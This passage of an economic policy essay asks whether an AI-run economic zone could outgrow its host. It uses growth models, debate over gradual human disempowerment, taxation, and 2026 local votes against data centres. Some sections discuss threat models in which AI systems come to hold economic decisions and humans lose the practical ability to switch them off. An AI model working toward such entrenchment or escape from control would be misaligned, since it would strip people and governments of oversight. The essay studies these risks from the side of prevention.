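Korean industry supplied Masan and hired its former workers. Industry beside an AI-run zone would also have to keep pace with an economy that might double every year. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson analyzes a similar race between countries and asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all the world's output without attacking anyone.

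In recent history countries have doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Once robots can build more robots, though, growth could speed up as an economy gets bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. His simple model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k measures how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies that do not trade start with 0.6 and 0.4 of the world's output, and k is 0.05 for both.

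| Years | Larger economy's output | Its growth rate | Smaller economy's output | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3% | 0.40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 4.3% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 7.5% | 0.67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 25 | 2.40 | 12% | 0.80 | 4% | 75% |
| 30 | 6.00 | 30% | 1.00 | 5% | 86% |

In the model, the larger economy's output becomes infinite after 33 years, so the model must fail before then. Until it fails, the larger economy's lead keeps growing, even though both economies use the same technology.

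A new zone is much smaller than its host. If it starts with 1 per cent of national output and has the same k as its host, it grows 0.05 per cent a year while the host grows almost 5 per cent. To grow as fast as the host, it would need a k 99 times higher. The zones in *AI 2027* have an advantage of that kind, because they can add robots while the rest of the economy has to wait for people. The advantage lasts only until the host adopts the same methods. If the host's firms bought the same AI and robots, they could keep the zone small, but they would also automate the human-run sectors that the boundary was supposed to protect.

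### Trade, chips and copying

Three of Davidson's four objections to his own argument are economic, and the first is trade. Countries that trade grow as one bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest if the other three-quarters traded among themselves. A leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, before it could cut the others off without falling behind. Trade strongly limits a zone at first, because a zone that makes 1 per cent of national output would lose nearly all its customers and suppliers in a break with its host, while the host would lose little. The limit disappears once the zone makes more than half of national output, because the host then has more to lose.

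The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production in particular depends on firms in different countries. Davidson thinks a leading country could withstand a break in trade. If the break cut everyone's output to a third, a country that had more than half the total would still have more than half, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss. A zone is more exposed than a country because its power lines and water pipes run across the second line. The host government could also cut them off under ordinary domestic law, without a treaty or a blockade. This limit weakens as the zone builds its own power stations and mines.

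Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A country behind the frontier can adopt technologies that took others years to develop, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. He also expects AI companies to help their customers catch up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn more by advising a German manufacturer than by refusing to. The first advanced robots might then come off German production lines. To stop this, a government would have to block its own companies' most profitable sales. Copying should be even easier within one country, since export controls do not apply between the zone and the rest of the country, and the government can order a firm to license its designs.

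One reader of the Forethought essay argued that engineers take apart a rival's product at human speed, so if the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, a copy is obsolete by the time it works. Davidson answered that the copiers would have capable AI too, either their own or rented from the leader. They disagreed mainly about how long everyone else would lack comparable AI, and the reader thought a lead of six months might be enough. Likewise, a host with AI as good as its zone's could copy the zone's machines almost as fast as the zone improved them, while a host that relied on human engineers could not.

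Another reader objected that economic size does not bring domination while nuclear deterrence holds. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot dictate to Russia. In a domestic zone, the host starts with the advantage because it has the army. It keeps that advantage at least until it buys its weapons and the software that runs them from the zone.

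Davidson also considers a single company, which resembles a zone more closely than a country does. He supposes it has a temporary monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. It would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects the first doublings to take about a year each, though he later raised his estimate of the chance. If every doubling took a year, the company would need almost nine years, and competitors and governments could respond in that time.

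### One government on both sides

The fourth objection is about precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson answers that this problem doesn't apply to a single country, because its government could stop part of the economy from splitting off.

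A government controls a domestic zone's permits, grid connection and land, and it can send inspectors. That control is the best reason to expect the zone to stay within bounds, and it has worked before. In 1985 Beijing took back many of Shenzhen's powers in a few months, and South Korea shut Kaesong with one announcement.

One reader of the essay asked where the government's power would come from. The government enforces the boundary with the support of the population. If the zone's owners held most of the wealth and everyone else was comparatively poor, the government might have little means left to oppose them.

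A government can also keep its full legal powers and still be unable to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that has the authority and physical access to switch off an AI system, but no workable alternative to it. Closing Kaesong cost South Korea less than 0.04 per cent of its output, but closing the zone in the earlier example, which starts at 1 per cent of national output and doubles every year, would cost 7 per cent after three years and half after seven. These figures exclude losses from outside firms that would fail without the zone's goods.

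The zone gives least cause for alarm in the same years when closing it would cost least. In this example, national output grows about 7 per cent in the third year, a rate most finance ministers would welcome. The same paper suggests keeping independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested plans for switching over. For a zone, this would mean power stations, farms and medicine factories that could run without it. These would cost more than buying from the zone, and the difference would grow each year, so each new government would be tempted to save the money.

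### Tax revenue and the people a state needs

Shenzhen's land leases spread quickly because mayors could make money from them. An AI-run zone could give a government far more money. If the zone in the example pays tax at the same rate as everyone else, its share of revenue matches its share of output. Even at half the normal rate, it supplies a third of all revenue after seven years and nearly four-fifths after ten. Officials would then have a strong reason to let the zone expand and little reason to enforce its limits.

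Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because they depend on people's work. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. The paper credits states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers with much of the growth of public schooling and voting rights. If AI does the work, that need fades, even if nobody abolishes elections.

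People could then grow richer while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Shares or state payments might raise everyone's income while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions. Politicians might still hold office but rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. The paper compares such states to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments collect little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the groups that matter, so they have less need to listen to anyone else.

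Kulveit and colleagues argue that sharing the zone's wealth does not remove the problem. The state gains power over people who live on its payments, and those people lose the influence that taxpayers have over it. The "citizen's dividend" in *AI 2040* would deliberately create this situation, and whoever runs the permit system behind it could threaten to stop the payments.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour:

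maximum labour tax revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The most a government can raise by taxing labour depends on the share of income that goes to owners of capital (α) and on how much taxed work people give up when the tax rises (ε). If ε is 0.5, a hypothetical value, a country where 40 per cent of income goes to capital could raise at most 46 per cent of output this way. If 90 per cent went to capital, the maximum would fall to under 10 per cent. A government that wanted to maintain its spending would then have to tax AI, and would depend on it for revenue.

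Irwin and colleagues also use the oil comparison, and they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of Kulveit's claim because many of their citizens are well off and have little say in government. The comparison is weaker for established democracies. Norway's government still answered to its voters after the country became an oil exporter, but it also kept taxing their wages, which the host of a large AI-run zone might be unable to do.

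In one reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, observes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is true, but it does not answer the argument that votes would count for less once politicians could govern without voters' work or taxes.

Jedlička (2026) makes a stronger reply in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' paper makes matters worse and that the society it describes slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, new technologies provoke movements against them, and those movements change what governments allow. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so resistance can begin long before they lose their jobs. He thinks the future could branch or reverse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see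 a steady decline.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. As Jedlička rightly notes, they give little space to cases where such spending fails. His own evidence is mostly historical analogy, which he says is meant to illustrate rather than predict. Both accounts can hold at different stages, because opposition is most useful while the state still needs the people who oppose the process. The outcome for a zone therefore depends on whether opponents organise early enough.

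### Protected trades and unwilling neighbours

Protected manufacturers in the Dominican Republic tolerated the export zones because the zones did not sell to their customers. A government could protect human workers from an AI-run zone in a similar way, by reserving some trades for them or by taxing the zone's goods at the second line, where they enter the domestic market. But the zone would still bid for the land and power those trades use. Suppose a bakery takes $100 a day and spends $60 on wages, $20 on rent, $10 on power and $10 on flour. If the zone's demand doubles rents and power prices, the bakery's costs rise to $130. Even if the law bans robot bakeries, this bakery would need customers who can pay 30 per cent more for bread.

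Americans have already begun to vote on this kind of competition. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by the elections site Ballotpedia reported in Giella (2026), *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 per cent of the overall vote went against data centres and names utility bills and pollution among the reasons.

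The ballot results overstate how unpopular data centres are in the average town. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and they would have done so where opposition was already strong. Still, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network of groups with AI-industry donors that spent millions of dollars on the elections to little effect. This is some evidence against the claim that companies will simply buy public consent with their wealth.

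The outcome for the projects is less clear. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters backed a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, which Giella reports is linked to Amazon. Prologis sued the city on 12 November, arguing that its permits and the $42 million it had spent gave it a right to finish. Four days later, Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* that construction was continuing.

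The city says it will defend the ban in court, but it changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres and kept issuing permits while a resident's appeal was pending. Some residents do not trust it to fight hard, and on 19 November they asked to join the lawsuit, arguing that the city and the developer "share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*).

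Other places have had similar trouble with projects proposed before the rules changed. Sunbury, also in Ohio, passed the same 25-megawatt limit, but in mid-November its lawyers were still working out whether it applied to a data centre that Amazon had announced, according to The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026). Residents think it should, because the city had not yet approved a development agreement. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre by five votes to none on 12 November under the old zoning rules, because the developers had applied before the city tightened them in October.

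Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved the country's first anti-data-centre referendum by roughly two to one in April, but the measure covers future data centres, and the city already had a project that President Trump supports (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). The Ohio Supreme Court kept a data centre measure in the town of Wilmington off the ballot in September (Shakur 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

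A local vote can stop the next project more reliably than the current one. This is useful with a zone that doubles every year, because half of the capacity it will have in a year has not been built yet. A host that froze new permits would stop most of the growth without touching what the owners had already built, and would avoid the kind of compensation claim that Honduras faces over Próspera.

Voters can be too slow to limit a fast-growing zone. Trenton began approving the Prologis project in September 2025, and its voters responded 14 months later. In that time, a zone that doubles every year would grow 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every six months would grow fivefold.

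At present, a town also loses little by turning away a data centre. It gives up some tax revenue and a few jobs, and its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere. A town whose schools already depended on the zone might vote differently. The November results are therefore good evidence about the early years of an AI-run zone but poor evidence about the later ones.

State governments may soon add to the limits. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centres. In Texas, where a sales tax exemption for data centres is costing the state a projected $3.3 billion, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Developers could not avoid state rules, as they could a town's, by moving to the next county.

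### Rival places with looser rules

Developers and their allies usually answer a refusal by pointing to other places that would say yes. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres after a developer had withdrawn its plan for one. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told the magazine Governing that the vote signalled the area was "closed for business". If only one town refuses, the developer moves the project elsewhere. Refusals by dozens of towns on the same day leave developers fewer places to go, though they can still choose another state or country.

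The pressure to loosen rules is stronger between countries. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which governments create a "parallel economic sphere" for AI, with exemptions from rules on land use, energy, data protection and intellectual property. They do so because their AI companies would otherwise fall behind China's or build in countries that are not democracies. The exempt companies could then buy up energy and logistics firms, bringing more of the economy under the looser rules. Heavily indebted governments would be reluctant to object, since they need growth to pay for pensions and health care. Carvalho expects AI companies to have much less power over governments if advanced AI turns out to be cheap to build.

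The owners of an AI-run zone could threaten every year to expand abroad instead. Suppose a host freezes its zone at a capacity of 1, and the owners invest all of the zone's output of new robots and machines in a rival country. If the combined capacity doubles every year, the rival's zone reaches 1 after one year, 3 after two and 7 after three. The host has kept its zone from growing but lost most of the industry. To prevent this, it would have to stop machines and designs from leaving the country as well as limit the zone's land, and the owners could still use their money to start again abroad. The treaty in *AI 2040* therefore limits both the United States and China and includes most other countries.

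Without a treaty, a host's best bargaining tool is its customers. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. AI companies measure and bill this use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. If a customer in Kenya buys $100 of AI services from a data centre in Texas and the tax is 10 per cent, the company owes Kenya $10. It would owe the same amount if it moved the data centre to a country with looser rules. The companies that rent out computing power would check the token counts, because an AI company could under-report its own.

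The tax would not cover shirts, cars or other goods that robots made in the zone, but ordinary tariffs could. Irwin and colleagues consider whether the countries with the leading AI companies could veto such taxes. A government with a large market could probably ignore the pressure, but one with a small market might have to choose between the tax and access to the best models.
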